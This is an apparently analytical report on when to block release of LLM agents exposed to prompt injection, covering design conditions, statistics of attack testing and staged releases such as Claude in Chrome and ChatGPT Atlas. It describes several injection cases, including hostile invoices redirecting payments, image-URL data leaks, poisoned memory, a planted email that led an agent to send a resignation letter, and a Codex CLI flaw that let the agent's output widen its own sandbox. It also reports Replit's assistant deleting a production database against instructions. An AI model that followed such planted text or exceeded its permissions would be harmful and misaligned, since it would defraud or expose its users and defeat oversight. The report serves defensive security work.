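- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

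An agent that needs all three must have supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Willison's version covers data theft, while Meta's also covers harmful actions, such as paying a fraudulent invoice. Under Meta's rule, the company's bank connection plausibly counts as a sensitive system, so even an assistant that can't search company records would have all three properties and need approval for its payments. Meta doesn't say how sensitive a system has to be, so a team in a hurry could argue that its own doesn't qualify.

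Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its owner through a spam message. The developer can remove any one of the properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, run in a test environment with no real data, or send new mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through, such as by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because text from the web could still be in the model's input if communication were restored.

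A team might instead split the work into separate sessions, each starting with an empty context. This fails if notes from one session feed into the next, because a hostile email can influence the notes. OpenAI lists this kind of poisoned memory among the failures teams should test for. Saved notes should therefore count as untrusted if the model wrote them after reading a stranger's text.

To clear the condition, the team lists every channel through which data can leave, including links, images and the payment reference. A tester then plants dummy records, acts as a hijacked model and tries to send the records out through each channel. If the team relies on human approval, the tester also checks what the approver sees. AWS describes a Bedrock Agents setting that pauses the agent before a chosen function runs and passes the function's name and parameter values to the application, which shows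 them to the user. The clerk sees the actual address rather than the model's description of it. She may still approve the action without reading, a risk that Meta acknowledges.

For the accounts assistant, the smallest fix is to remove the record search from any run that reads suppliers' emails. Scanning outgoing messages for private data is a weaker fix. Li and colleagues scan for protected values in several encodings, but they acknowledge that this misses data that has been paraphrased, translated or split up.

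### Tools run with the company's broad credentials

Developers can save time by giving an application one login with enough access for all its users. Suppose the accounts assistant searches company records with a login that can open the payroll. A junior clerk with no access to payroll can find out what the finance director earns by asking the assistant. A hostile email could also lead the model to open the payroll. Like Hardy's compiler, the assistant uses its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks it.

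The third condition blocks release if tools run with the application's broad credentials instead of the user's rights. The assistant should have no more rights than the user, and it may need fewer. A clerk who can pay up to £50,000, for example, doesn't need an assistant that can do the same. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that each cover one task and one resource, with the resource itself checking each request. It also recommends giving the assistant its own identity so the logs show whether the clerk or the assistant made a payment.

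Broad credentials are dangerous even without an attacker. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. An attacker who hijacked the assistant would have had the same permissions.

Narrow credentials limit the damage from an injection but don't replace the register check. The clerk in the hostile-invoice example is allowed to pay invoices, so an assistant limited to her permissions would still pay the criminal. If the assistant instead processes emails as they arrive, there is no requesting user whose permissions it can use, so it needs its own login that can only read open orders and the register and make capped payments.

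A reviewer can clear the condition with a list of every credential the application holds and what each one permits. A tester then signs in as the least privileged user and calls each tool directly to request records that user is not allowed to see. The database itself should refuse these requests, in case a bug in the application lets them through. Some of this is already standard in audits. For example, the AI Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of testable requirements from the security project OWASP, includes a check that agents' credentials rotate on a defined schedule.

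The smallest repair is to remove permissions that no task uses, which may only require a change of settings. Applying each user's own access rights in every connected system takes more work. The team should also make credentials expire quickly because, as OpenAI points out, stopping a task may not cancel a credential that another service already holds.

### The model decides what it may do

Some applications have a check that the model controls. A `pay_invoice` tool might include an `approved` parameter that the model sets to "true". The system prompt might tell the model to pay only invoices that look authorised. The list of permitted tools might be in a file that the model can edit. In each case, an attacker who misleads the model also gets past the check.

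CIS prohibits applications from relying on "the probabilistic judgment of an LLM" to decide whether an action is authorised, and requires deterministic logic outside the model to decide instead. The rule comes from the CIS companion guide, as reproduced in *CIS Safeguards for AI Tooling*, an implementation guide for IT teams. Sander (2026) discloses in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* that his company, the security vendor Astrix, was the companion guide's principal author. Astrix may gain from strict rules, but a company can follow this one with a few lines of its own code.

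Help Net Security describes a 2025 flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, that let the agent's own output redefine the boundary of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. A reviewer who asked where the boundary was stored and what could change it would have had a fair chance of noticing the flaw.

It is harder to say whether a second model may approve the first model's actions. OpenAI treats a reviewing model as advisory. The model can flag unclear cases for human review, but it should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. Meta prefers conventional safeguards and human approval for now, but intends to research whether "oversight agents" could one day provide the supervision its rule requires. The CIS wording would not allow this, however well the agents performed.

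The stricter view seems right for a release decision in 2026, because the second model often reads text that the attacker wrote. Li and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a reviewer judges an add-on by its written description and the agent later follows that same description. In their system, permissions come only from the user's authenticated request, so the model's output cannot create or widen them.

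To verify this condition, reviewers examine the code that allows or refuses a call and check that nothing the model wrote can determine the decision. A tester then uses the application's own tools to try to change its settings, tool list and approval records. The smallest repair for the `approved` parameter is to delete it and have the program look for an approval that the clerk recorded through a separate screen. A permissions file needs to move to a location the assistant's login can't write to.

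### Model output runs or appears on screen unchecked

Model output can do harm without any tool call. If a chat window displays formatted text, a reply may include an image hosted on an attacker's server. The user's browser requests the image as soon as the reply appears, and the image's URL can contain private data. An application that passes model output to a database or a command line is also exposed to older kinds of injection. The fifth condition blocks release if another program executes or renders model output without checking it first.

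The team can easily miss this failure because it may not think of a chat window as a tool. Even the version of the accounts assistant that can only show the clerk a summary would fail if it could search company records and its summaries could load images from anywhere. To clear the condition, the team lists every program that interprets the model's output. A tester then sends each program harmless sample markup or commands in place of the model's output and confirms that nothing loads or runs outside the permitted limits. The smallest repair is to show plain text on the summary screen and, for a database, to use parameterised queries that the developers wrote in advance.

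Coding agents are a harder case because they are built to run the model's output. A list of approved commands is not always enough. Help Net Security reports a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the environment commands ran in, so that running an approved command also ran the attacker's code. The list made the attack easier because Cursor approved those commands automatically. A sandbox that restricts network access and contains no valuable credentials limits what any command can do.

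OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that reads a hidden instruction in a project's files to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may propose these changes but has no permission to merge them, and the project's rules should block them. The agent may waste some time, but it doesn't harm the live product.

### Low-value and read-only tools

Critics can object that such rules are too blunt. A tool that looks up the weather doesn't need the same controls as one that pays invoices, and a company that blocks both will lose useful software for no gain in safety.

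The conditions already allow for this with many tools. A tool that looks up the weather for a city in a fixed list isn't privileged, because it reads no private data and affects nobody. Low-value tools can also pass if their limits are low. If the company lets the assistant spend up to £20 a day on postage without approval, that cap is the policy check. The cap has to apply to the day's total, since a hijacked model could otherwise make a thousand small payments.

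"Read-only" is a less reliable sign of safety. A read-only tool may have access to sensitive data such as payroll records, and one that fetches web pages can send data out in the URLs it requests. For this reason, the travel assistant in Meta's example may visit URLs from trusted sources but not ones it constructs itself. Tools also change after approval. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to write, and advises keeping any new capability switched off until the connection's owner has reviewed it. Help Net Security reports that the MCP package postmark-mcp went through fifteen clean versions before its maker added a line that leaked data.

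OWASP scales its standard to risk by assigning each of the 191 requirements to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI application, including internal and low-risk ones. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. The accounts assistant would need at least level 2. But OWASP leaves the method of assessing risk to other frameworks, so a team under pressure could choose too low a level. Someone outside the team should confirm the choice.

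The objection is strongest against the rule on private data, untrusted content and outward channels, because that rule applies even when the data is trivial. An assistant that reads a colleague's email and replies with free times from a calendar has all three, and requiring someone to approve every reply would defeat its purpose. A team could reasonably restrict the assistant to sending a list of free times in a fixed format. If the assistant has to write freely, the team would need an exception that names the data at risk.

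Some applications will fit neither solution. Meta concedes that its rule suits some sought-after uses badly, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. OpenAI warns that overly strict controls can push people towards tools with less oversight. These are good reasons to look for a less burdensome check or a narrower task, but they don't make an unchecked payment any safer. David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

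## Second position: block the release when attack tests are missing or failed

Under the second position, the company judges the finished application by how well it resists attack. Testers plant hostile text wherever an outsider could and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that cause a harmful effect. The company blocks the release if nobody has run the tests, or if the results are worse than a limit it set beforehand. An application can pass even if the model is the only safeguard against a stranger's email triggering a payment, so the safety of the release depends heavily on the quality of the measurement.

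### Why measure the finished application

A design review checks what the developers think they have built, which may differ from the actual code. The plans for the accounts assistant may show a register check before every payment, while the code skips the check for payments in foreign currencies. A review of the plans alone could also have missed the sandbox flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Testers who attack the running program may find such a gap without knowing beforehand that it exists.

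Testing can also justify releasing useful products that can't meet the design conditions. A browser agent operates websites for its user, so it reads pages written by strangers while it is signed in to the user's accounts. Its tools are mostly clicks and keystrokes, and code can't check what a click on a given spot will do as easily as it can check an account number against a register. Under the first position, few browser agents could ship without constant human approval, even if their developers had made them highly resistant to attacks.

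Yet agents with the same access can differ widely in how well they resist attacks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent found that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A rule based only on whether an agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out would treat the two configurations alike.

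Companies can also compare attack success rates between versions and suppliers. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic showing that attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. A company choosing between these models would not find that difference in its application's design documents. Because Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5, the company should repeat the comparison on its own application.

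### The least that counts as a test

Two public guides can help teams design attack tests. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in 2025. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces that pairs ordinary user tasks with attacks planted in what the tools return. CAISI added attacks with more serious goals, such as running malicious code and stealing data in bulk, repeated the attacks, and reported results for each goal separately. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection as a separate test from direct injection, so a team that has only typed hostile requests into a chat window has not run the indirect test.

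**Channels and actions.** The test has to cover every channel that carries untrusted text, combined with every privileged action. For the accounts assistant, testers might prepare the following:

| Channel | What the tester plants | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|
| Email body | An invoice that directs payment to an unregistered account | A supplier's notice of a new telephone number |
| Attachment | The same invoice as a document, with some text invisible to a human reader | An invoice with a page of ordinary terms |
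| Web page | A hostile page that the assistant opens while looking up a supplier | The supplier's normal website |
| Tool result | A hostile entry in a free-text field of the order database | A routine delivery note |
| Tool description | An add-on whose description tells the model to send data elsewhere | The same add-on with its normal description |
| Stored memory | A note that the assistant wrote after reading a hostile email | A note of a supplier's preferred contact |

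Each channel needs tests for at least three effects: a payment to an outsider, a leak of private data, and an unauthorised message in the company's name. That makes 18 combinations. Each combination needs its own result because an average can hide a weak one. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, while the same attack on a system with a graphical interface had a 17.8% chance of working on the first try.

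Testers should score each attack by what happened, because a model can say that it has spotted a suspicious instruction and still call `pay_invoice`. The test therefore runs against a dummy bank, and an attack succeeds if the bank receives an order that it shouldn't. It also helps to count the harmful calls that the model made but a policy check refused. If the register check blocked all 40 attempted payments, the attack success rate for payments is zero, but the model is easy to mislead and may cause harm with a tool that has no such check.

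The tests should include attacks that don't look like commands. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested his own open-source injection detector on three outside collections of attacks. With only its pattern-matching rules switched on, the detector caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly overrode instructions, but 35% to 45% of subtle ones without the usual giveaway words. Its overall detection rate ranged from 55.2% to 85.2% depending on the collection. A team could improve its score by choosing a collection full of obvious attacks, so someone other than the developers should choose the collection.

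**Repetition.** Because a model's output varies, one failed attack is weak evidence of resistance, and testers need to repeat each one.

Testers also need to run harmless tasks and count how many the application completes, because an assistant that refuses to process any email would have a perfect attack score. Small sets of harmless samples can miss false alarms. One of Munirathinam's detectors produced no extra false alarms on 56 harmless samples, but it raised the false alarm rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on a second set of 339, chosen to contain words that often appear in attacks.

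He also tested a combination of detectors on 50 artificial business documents, 30 of them hostile. It caught 22 of the hostile documents, and his reported accuracy implies that it also flagged two of the 20 harmless ones. Twenty documents are too few to estimate a false positive rate reliably, but an accounts department that lost one genuine invoice in ten to false alarms would soon switch the detector off.

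**Retesting.** A result applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and settings. Even a setting that seems unrelated to security can matter. With safeguards on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8's browser agent was 0.5% when the model reasoned at length before acting and zero when it did not. A team should repeat the full test when it changes the model, the system prompt or a tool, and should keep every attack that has worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar routine for jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's restrictions). OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks.

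### Conditions that block the release

Four stop-ship criteria follow from this programme:

1. Nobody has run an injection test on the version that the company wants to release.
2. Testers have left out a channel that carries untrusted text, or haven't combined it with one of the privileged actions.
3. Testers have caused a critical effect that they can reproduce.
4. The attack success rate may be above the limit that the company set before testing.

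The first two conditions extend the fuzzing precedent, under which missing evidence is enough to stop a release. They are easy to check because a reviewer needs only the list of channels and the test log. A team that runs out of time to test a channel can switch it off, for example by shipping the assistant without web access.

The third condition needs a definition of "reproducible", because the same email may work once and then fail. If it works 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten repeat attempts will all fail, and a developer in a hurry could dismiss the first success as a fluke. Testers can prevent this by saving the tool call that the model made and sending it straight to the program. If the dummy bank receives the payment again, they have reproduced the fault, because the first attempt already showed that the model can produce the call.

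The fourth condition should apply to the highest attack success rate that the results leave plausible, rather than the observed rate. Otherwise, a team could pass by running ten trials and seeing no successful attacks, a result compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. Using the highest plausible rate also gives teams a reason to test more.

The third condition partly overrides the fourth. Under the third, one reproducible payment to a stranger stops the release, so an allowance of, say, one success in a thousand never applies to that effect. For critical effects, the fourth condition's limit only determines how many clean runs the team needs. It works as an allowance for lesser effects, such as a misleading summary.

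This is a problem for the browser agents that seemed to support the second position. An agent with a 0.5% attack success rate would fail the third condition if the attacks included transfers from the user's bank account. To ship such an agent, a company has to either accept a small rate of critical harm, with a senior manager signing the exception, or keep the agent away from websites where a hijack would cause critical harm.

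### What a clean result is worth

Suppose testers attack the assistant 300 times through one channel and no attack works. If each run has the same probability *p* of a harmful effect and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%, because a true rate of 1% or higher would produce that many clean runs less than one time in twenty.

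But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *m* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is about 63%. An application could therefore pass a 300-run test and still be more likely than not to pay an attacker who sends it 100 emails.

If testers see some successes, the upper limit rises and the team needs more runs to show the same thing:

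| Harmful effects seen | Upper limit after 300 runs | Runs needed for an upper limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 470 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | about 775 |

These limits apply to one combination of channel and effect at a time. Testing 18 combinations 300 times each takes 5,400 runs. A team that wants 95% confidence that all 18 rates are below 1% needs about 590 clean runs for each combination, or about 10,600 in total. Software can run the tests unattended because the dummy bank records every successful attack.

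Comparing two versions takes far more runs than checking one. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 runs of each version. With 300 runs of each, a team would notice the doubling less than one time in five. A team that only wants to know whether the new version is worse can use a one-sided test, which needs about 1,800 runs of each. These sample sizes weaken the claim that a number makes versions easy to compare. A modest test can detect a large change, but a small team will struggle to measure differences between rates that are already low.

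These calculations all assume that runs are independent, but test runs often aren't. Testers may write 30 hostile emails and send each one ten times. If the application fails on an email once, it will probably fail on it again, so testers learn less from the ten runs than they would from ten different emails. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of runs per email and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to only about 55 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Repeats are still necessary because outputs vary, but after a few runs of each attack, the team learns more from new attacks.

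The team also has to fix the number of runs in advance and report every test. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, the application still has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test with no successful attacks. If the team runs the test five times and submits only the best result, that chance rises to about 22%. The team may rerun the test after a real repair if the log shows both results and what changed in between.

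The most doubtful assumption is that the test attacks resemble real ones, because the 1% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Attackers who adapt their text to the defences can succeed much more often than a fixed set of test attacks does. Running the test more times also doesn't account for attacks the testers didn't think of.

### The rates that developers publish

A company building on someone else's model may hope that the developer has already done this testing, and Anthropic publishes a good deal of its own. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, says the model is similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so a company shouldn't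 assume the improvement covers every kind of hostile text.

The July figures for Opus 5 therefore roughly indicate how well the newer model resists attacks. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, the success rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Anthropic's browser agent in any of 129 test scenarios.

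That is an impressive result, but by the 3/*n* rule, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what users do online, up to about 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable to the same attacks. A company that calls the model from its own program should also find out which of the safeguards in Anthropic's products it will get.

The newest results are for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model meant for quick, repetitive work, which might appeal to a company with thousands of invoices to process. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use settings. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan test, mostly when operating a graphical interface. Switching to Haiku 5.5 would call for a full retest.

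OpenAI's overview for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol". It doesn't give an attack success rate, a number of attempts or a description of the test. Sol's attack success rate was 20.0% within 15 attempts, so "significantly more robust" could mean 12% or 1%, a difference that would matter a great deal to an accounts department using the model.

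OpenAI did publish a score for the earlier GPT-5.5, but VentureBeat notes that the test covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services, and used attacks that OpenAI already knew. The score also measured resistance, so higher was better, unlike an attack success rate. A buyer can't compare such a score with Anthropic's browser figures to learn which model is safer.

Even within one developer's results, small differences between models may mean little. Anthropic tested browser agents with an automated attacker that combined many techniques known to work. With improved safeguards, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.9% against Sonnet 4.5, based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts in each configuration. Telling those two rates apart reliably would take about 10,000 independent attempts on each model. The improved safeguards had a much clearer effect,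 cutting the rate for Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%.

The published figures can also show how far the independence assumption holds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results for one, ten and 100 attempts, and other reports give similar series for later models. The fourth column shows the rate expected from the single-attempt result if attempts were independent.

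| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | 38%; 99% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% | Schneier on Security |

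The real rate is lower than the prediction in every row, although rounding may explain part of the gap in the last two. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. A persistent attacker soon succeeds in the easy ones and keeps failing in the hard ones, so extra attempts add less and less. If *p* varies between scenarios, the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m* can't exceed the value calculated from the average *p*.

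The 63% figure for 100 attempts at a 1% rate is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, as long as the attacker only repeats the same kind of attempt. That should not reassure a company whose application is one of the easy scenarios. The company can find out whether it is by testing more channels and more kinds of attack.

### Choosing a limit

No major developer appears to publish a prompt injection rate above which it would not release a model. Developers do set other gates. OpenAI defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability that triggers stronger protections, and it required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone used the model internally. For prompt injection, Anthropic publishes rates and OpenAI claims an improvement, but neither company states in the summary of its September model what result would have been unacceptable.

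There may be a good reason for this. A model's developer doesn't know whether customers will connect the model to a weather service or a bank account, so a single limit would be too strict for some and too lax for others. The company that builds the application does know, and it can calculate a limit from two numbers its managers can discuss: how many attempts an attacker will get, and what chance of a successful attack the company will accept.

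Suppose the finance director accepts a 5% chance that an attacker with 100 independent attempts obtains a payment. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.05%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 5,800 test runs with no successful attack, or roughly 58 per attempt. The company can reduce the number of runs needed by limiting the attacker's attempts, for example by letting the assistant process only a few emails from unknown senders each day. The reduction is smaller than it appears if one person can write from many addresses.

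The risk is greater for a vendor selling the assistant to 1,000 companies, because an attacker can send one email to each without arousing much suspicion at any of them. At a success rate of 1%, about ten customers would lose money. To hold the chance of even one theft to 5%, the vendor would need around 58,000 clean runs and would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. It would be less work to write the register check and use the attack tests for `send_email` and other tools where no simple rule will do.

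## Third position: release in stages and keep fixed blockers few

Under the third position, a company accepts that testing cannot remove all risk before launch and focuses on limiting harm. In a staged release, the company first gives the application to a few people, or gives it few powers, and expands either as evidence comes in. A fault blocks the first stage only if it would prevent the company from detecting, stopping or repairing harm.

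### Why release before anyone has solved injection

If the standard were zero risk, no application that reads strangers' text could ship. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI shared David C's doubt that anyone will ever fully solve injection, and compared it to scams aimed at people. Banks issue payment cards knowing that thieves will steal some, and they contain the losses with spending limits, fraud monitoring and a phone number for reporting theft.

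Supporters also argue that real use exposes attacks that laboratory testing misses. Anthropic wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or how hostile content appears there.

OpenAI's experience with Atlas, a browser with an agent that could operate websites, partly supports this. Two months after the launch, OpenAI reported on an automated attacker, a language model trained by trial and error to hijack the agent. The attacker drafts an injection, a simulator runs the agent against it, and the attacker studies the agent's reasoning and actions before trying again. It found strategies that had not appeared in the human testers' work or in outside reports. In one case, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. These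 attacks are evidence that OpenAI's earlier tests were incomplete, but OpenAI found them in its own laboratory and might have done so without launching.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Anthropic's staff were already using early versions of its browser agent for calendars, expense reports and draft emails, and waiting keeps that help from customers. The company also called its safety work urgent because other browser agents were already appearing. By this reasoning, a cautious company that waits may leave users with a less cautious company's product. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both arguments, and the second could justify almost any launch date.

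A small release limits the harm. Suppose 1% of users each meet one attack that reaches the model, and 11.2% of those attacks succeed, the rate Anthropic measured before its pilot. A release to 1,000 people would then harm about one person, while a release to a million would harm about 1,100. But the 1,000 users would meet only about ten attacks, which limits what developers can learn from a pilot of that size.

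### How to keep a release small

A pilot restricts who can use the application, and the choice of people matters as well as the number. Anthropic looked for trusted testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. This protects the testers but makes them unlike the general public. Leaving a feature off by default has a similar effect on a larger scale, because only people who want it enough to look for it will run the risk.

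A company can block types of site, such as banks, or types of action, such as buying shares, where a hijack would do serious harm. As with a disabled tool, the program has to enforce the block. Lists of blocked sites are never complete. Anthropic admits in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that it has probably missed some sites, and asks users to report them.

Spending and rate limits cap losses, but the maximum loss depends on how soon someone reviews the payments. If the accounts assistant can pay £500 a day and a clerk reviews its payments every Friday, an attacker could take £2,500 in a working week. A daily review cuts that to £500. A vendor with 1,000 customers under the same cap still faces losses of up to £500,000 a day, so it also needs a limit across all customers, such as a pause on payments when many of them suddenly pay the same new account.

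Monitoring requires a log that the application can't alter and that separates the application's actions from its user's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) includes both requirements among its principles for Windows agents, which run under their own accounts and should keep a tamper-evident log (one that shows whether anyone has changed it).

A remote off switch lets the company stop every copy of the application at once. For a hosted application, this can be a setting on the server. An installed program has to check with the server before it acts and refuse to act if it gets no response. Otherwise, an attacker could keep it running by blocking the connection. The switch should also cancel queued payments and revoke the application's credentials.

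A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. For the accounts assistant, the company could set up a dummy business with a dummy bank and pay anyone who gets money out of it. Rewarding that result, rather than strange replies from the model, keeps the reports useful. The company also needs staff to fix the reported flaws.

Finally, the company states in advance what evidence it needs before widening access and what result would send the application back a stage. A pilot without incidents is weak evidence on its own, because criminals have little reason to attack a product with 1,000 users. The company can make up for this by planting harmless test attacks in the live system and checking whether the application, its monitors and its staff catch them.

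### Claude for Chrome, from pilot to general release

Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, is the extension that runs Anthropic's browser agent in Google's Chrome browser. It is a useful case because Anthropic published attack success rates at each of three stages:

| Date | Who gained access | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% before mitigations, 11.2% after |
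| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker combining known techniques | 1.4% with Opus 4.5 and improved safeguards |
| August 2026 | All paid plans | 129 scenarios with stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% with Opus 5 and all safeguards, 0.3% with Fable 5 |

The tests differ, so the last column doesn't show a steady fall on one scale.

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the extension in an experimental mode that acted without asking the user. In one successful attack, an email claimed that security rules required the user to delete messages, and Claude emptied the inbox. The new mitigations stopped that attack. They also cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, including invisible form fields.

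Pilot users had more protection than the tested mode offered. They chose which sites Claude could use, and it asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked sites for financial services, adult content and pirated content. Willison noted that the defaults kept users involved, but he still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining how releasing such a product without complete protection could be a good idea.

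Anthropic's condition for widening access was to consider more kinds of attack and get the rates "much closer to zero". It set no number, so an outsider can't tell whether it met the condition. When the extension moved from preview to beta in November, Anthropic acknowledged that even a 1% rate represented "meaningful risk".

A different kind of flaw came to light in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that the security firm Manifold had found that any other browser extension could start one of Claude's nine built-in tasks and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The attack worked because Claude's extension didn't check whether a click came from a person. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had turned on the mode that acts without asking. No injection test would have found it, because the attack didn't depend on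 fooling the model, but an ordinary code review might have.

Anthropic released the extension to all paid plans on 26 August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two safeguards around the model. Probes scan incoming pages and emails for likely injections, and a classifier compares each action with the user's request before it runs. Claude now approves actions it judges safe, unless the user switches this off. According to Clubic's *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets*, purchases and sharing personal data still need explicit permission. Clubic presents the new action check as Anthropic's response to the July flaws. It isn't clear that the check would stop a forged click, because the forgery imitates the user request that the classifier relies on.

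The August results also cast doubt on November's 1.4%. On the newer test, Anthropic found that the best safeguards of November 2025 cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The attacks and settings differed, but people who joined in November were probably less safe against a skilled attacker than the 1.4% implied. This supports keeping early releases small and treating the zero from August with caution. According to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026), the testers wrote those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than the newer models that scored zero, and ran each scenario ten times.

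Anthropic also loosened several restrictions together. It expanded access on the same day it introduced automatic approval, and Claude now asks for permission to open financial sites, which Anthropic blocked during the pilot. If losses rose in September, the company would find it harder to identify the cause than if it had made one change at a time.

Although the extension is now generally available, Anthropic still strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts or to open work accounts with sensitive company data, which would cover most of what an accounts department does. Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026) noted that Anthropic's help centre still called the browser version a beta the day after the announcement.

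It is hard to tell how much the pilot contributed to the improvement. Anthropic collects attacks for its training library from real-world monitoring, automated attackers and outside testers, but it didn't state in its November and August announcements how many came from each source, or whether any attack harmed an early user.

### OpenAI's browser agent and Microsoft's Windows agents

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 as a rival to Chrome and relied less on keeping its audience small. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's security chief said the safeguards included a rapid response system to detect and block attack campaigns, a logged-out mode in which the agent acts without access to the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode that keeps the user involved on sensitive sites. Within days, people posted examples of successful injections.

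OpenAI then ran the find-and-repair loop that this position recommends. When its automated attacker discovered a new class of attack, OpenAI trained the agent's model against it, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and sent the update to all Atlas users. It also advised users to stay logged out where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as telling the agent to handle their email however it sees fit. That advice is hard to follow when the assistant's job is to process an inbox.

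Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, a month after OpenAI announced its retirement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Atlas is shutting down and it has some homework left* (2026) describes OpenAI moving Atlas's features into its other products, not responding to attacks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that OpenAI has since added tab control to a Chrome extension that is available on all ChatGPT plans and has about 7 million users.

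Microsoft moved more slowly and put more of the protection in the operating system. It first released Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in a PC's apps and files, to Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test early versions. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) describes a gradual rollout that excluded the European Economic Area and started with "a narrow set of use cases". The Windows setting that enables the agent is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on.

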